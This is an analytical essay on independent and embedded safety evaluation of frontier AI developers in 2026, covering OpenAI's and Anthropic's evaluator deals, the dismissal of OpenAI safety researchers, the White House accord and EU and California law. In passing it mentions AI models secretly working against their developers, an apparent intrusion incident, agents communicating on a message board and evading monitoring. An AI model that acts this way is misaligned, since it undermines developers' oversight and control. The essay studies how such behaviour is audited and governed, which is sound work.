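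Funding should not be an obstacle, since Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, a combined average of at least $400 million a year. The deal is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic promised to name more evaluators, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers.

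### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on the same day as Amodei that his company would also admit embedded evaluators and give them "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws mainly on the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Length of the first phase | What it can publish |
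|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not reported | Findings, subject to redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
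| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and correct faults | Not reported | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

These engagements are much longer than the investigation that followed the Hugging Face intrusion. Apollo is sending six people for four months, which is about 24 person-months if they all work full time. The three investigators from METR and Redwood had at most 18 person-days on OpenAI's premises. They had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

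Apollo's terms with OpenAI are the most detailed. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The same principle applies to redactions from Apollo's reports. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. These terms improve on those for an evaluation in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

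A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from computer logs. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes it harder to publish what employees know if there is no computer record of it.

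Critics complained that none of this gave assessors access like an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team talks with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

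OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to people who weren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models that mattered most for checking important safety claims.

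The critics are right about the promise. An employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and couldn't read Slack would find it hard to do the job. OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. But limited access can be enough for a limited question. Apollo will test four specific claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, and it will have training data, rewards and the models' reasoning to test them with. (Mother Jones, one of the harshest critics, disclosed that its parent company has sued OpenAI.)

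The scope of the assessments is a bigger problem for follow-through. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors might find evidence of whether staff obey OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts, but nobody seems to be assigned to check. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of monitoring, which could cover compliance with the rule. Transluce also hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to learn how test results affect model release decisions.

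### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

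Two of the three researchers said OpenAI had linked their dismissal to their dealings with outsiders. Korbak wrote that he was told, with no details and nothing in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

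OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They did not say what the three had shared or with whom.

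These statements don't show who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details. But if the rules for talking to an assessor are unclear, even a justified dismissal can frighten other employees into saying less. Wang warned that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI said at the time that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and METR was among the four it announced in November. That counts against a complete break, but the limited scope of METR's work gives some support to the fear of a pullback. Balesni later said he had seen outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He had asked colleagues why they were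 having these conversations at all, since Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access.

Apollo's rule about unapproved staff matters more after these dismissals. An assessor would want to hear from a team like the one that noticed the agents' message board in May. Its members may hesitate to speak if they expect the company to join the conversation and don't know what they are allowed to say. OpenAI could reduce that hesitation by publishing what employees may tell assessors and guaranteeing that nobody will be punished for following those rules.

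### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly because it considers the work urgent, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The company thinks the money should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments. On the day it announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter that called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent" and set three minimum conditions.

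- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them.
- It should not accept any payment or reward that depends on what it finds.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help other businesses use Claude, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. A harsh report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Accenture may still do honest work, since a scandal over a lenient evaluation would also hurt its business. But it stands to lose more than the evaluation fee if it offends Anthropic.

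METR comes much closer to meeting the conditions. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it is discussing an embedded role at Anthropic that it would pay for itself. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties are harder to assess than a contract, and we can't judge from them whether METR's conclusions are wrong. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports included plenty of criticism that a reviewer who favored the company could have left out.

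An unpaid evaluator still needs the company's permission for access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that METR received no payment for its recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, but that Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR approved the final text. Paying evaluators from a shared pool would not remove the need for permission if each developer could still choose its evaluator. Gujarat combined a shared pool with random assignment of auditors.

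According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Turning down that much money is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But Mowshowitz thinks its work at OpenAI looks much like contract work, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. That work may reduce risk faster than a public report would, but it is less useful to an outsider who wants to know whether OpenAI fixed what Goodfire found.

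### The White House accord

On 29 September, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length.

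1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it gets into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that "any issues are remediated".
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes any problems they identify.

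The accord's third layer is a promise to be audited and its fourth is a promise to act on the audit, which makes it stronger on follow-through than either company's embedded programme. It also sensibly gives responsibility to a board committee, which is senior enough to challenge managers who would rather spend the money elsewhere. The official responsible for the fire guidance before Grenfell was not that senior.

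The accord's weakness is that it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new legal duty and that Trump called it morally binding. It also doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that turning the steps into law later might make sense.

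Outsiders might not be able to tell whether a committee has kept its promise. Each company could make the accord easier to check by naming the committee's members and the outside auditor, then reporting once a year how many problems the auditor had found and how many remained. It could do this without revealing any secrets about its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has said its four agreements support its commitments under the accord. The agreements cover part of the third layer, but whether OpenAI fixes the problems the assessors find will depend on the second and fourth layers.

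### What the law adds

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning dangers on a very large scale. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework (a written policy for managing catastrophic risks) that meets the code's criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

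The code also calls for signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. It makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that searches for an evaluator and can't find one. The developer gives the AI Office any available reports from these evaluators, along with its own account of the model's risks. The code requires signatories to make somebody responsible for managing systemic risks, but it doesn't require a public reply to each of an evaluator's recommendations.

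The Act gives the European Commission stronger powers than any private evaluator has. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. If the evaluation raises serious concerns about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026. A private evaluator's report is only advice, but it could prompt the Commission to investigate and demand the changes the report recommends.

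California takes a lighter approach. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to hire an evaluator or follow an evaluator's advice. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and reports of safety incidents.

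Fining companies for breaking their own promises favors companies that promise less. If a developer's framework says it will answer every outside recommendation within 30 days and it takes 40, it has arguably broken the framework. A competitor that promised only to "consider" outside advice would not risk a fine for the same delay. A law that set the same deadline for everyone would remove this advantage without requiring anyone to judge whether the recommendations were right.

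California also went to court in November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He said the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro. No court has ruled on these allegations. The case could matter for audits if it ends in a settlement like BP's over Texas City, which made an outside auditor's feasible recommendations binding. The AI developers have not voluntarily agreed to anything that strict.

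### Levels of assurance

The word "audit" can describe anything from reading a company's documents to months of testing inside it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI in general. The second level, which they want the most advanced developers to reach soon, requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the organisation.

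The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to affect their conclusions, which METR could not do when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. This level would be extremely demanding because auditors would have to check the evidence itself for signs that someone had altered it or left something out.

OpenAI's new agreements don't fit neatly into one level. Apollo will see a great deal of private material, as the second level requires, but it will examine a few claims about models rather than the whole company. Someone told only that Apollo had audited OpenAI might think it had checked much more. Publishing the level and scope of each assessment would help prevent this misunderstanding.

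Brundage and colleagues also propose rules for reporting audit results. Every report would give its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations in a standard form. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Each report would also list the assumptions behind its findings, and the findings would lapse automatically if those assumptions stopped being true. Readers could then see at once, for example, that METR's verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 did not extend to Anthropic's next model.

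They want auditors to protect their independence by disclosing financial relationships and waiting before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They suggest standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and an urgent search for ways to make auditors rely less on income from the companies they audit. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Governments could also require audits when they buy AI systems, and insurers could clarify which AI risks they cover.

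Most of these measures are meant to make audits honest, thorough and common. They would get companies to act on audit findings mainly by making a bad report expensive to ignore, for example if it lost the company a government contract. The proposal would be stronger if buyers also asked whether the company had fixed the problems its last auditor found. Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal. Not every contributor endorses every claim.

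### What the companies had promised in writing

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI developers against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on internal audit, in which a company's own independent staff check whether its controls work. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, at 50%, while Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each got 25%.

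The scores for risk ownership were also low. Microsoft received 75% as the only company to explicitly name senior executives as the owners of particular risks. Anthropic and Nvidia got 50% for describing related roles less completely, and the other nine scored 25% or below. All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

These figures measure only what companies had put in writing. A developer could have good auditors and never mention them in its framework, or promise an audit and not carry it out. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement and on standards from older industries that AI developers may have good reasons to adapt. Some frameworks have since changed, including Anthropic's, which now lets an outside reviewer publish criticism when a full review takes place. That would probably earn it some credit for non-interference.

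The gap between companies suggests that many could do better without new research. A developer that adopted the best governance promises any of the 12 had already made would have scored 75% in that category, compared with a median of 20%. Naming an owner for each risk or giving internal auditors access to the safety team is much easier than working out how a model behaves when it doesn't detect a test. The accord's second layer now calls for an internal team to check the controls, so the companies that signed it have agreed to something close to internal audit. Their next frameworks should describe that team, including whom it reports to and what happens when managers disagree with it.
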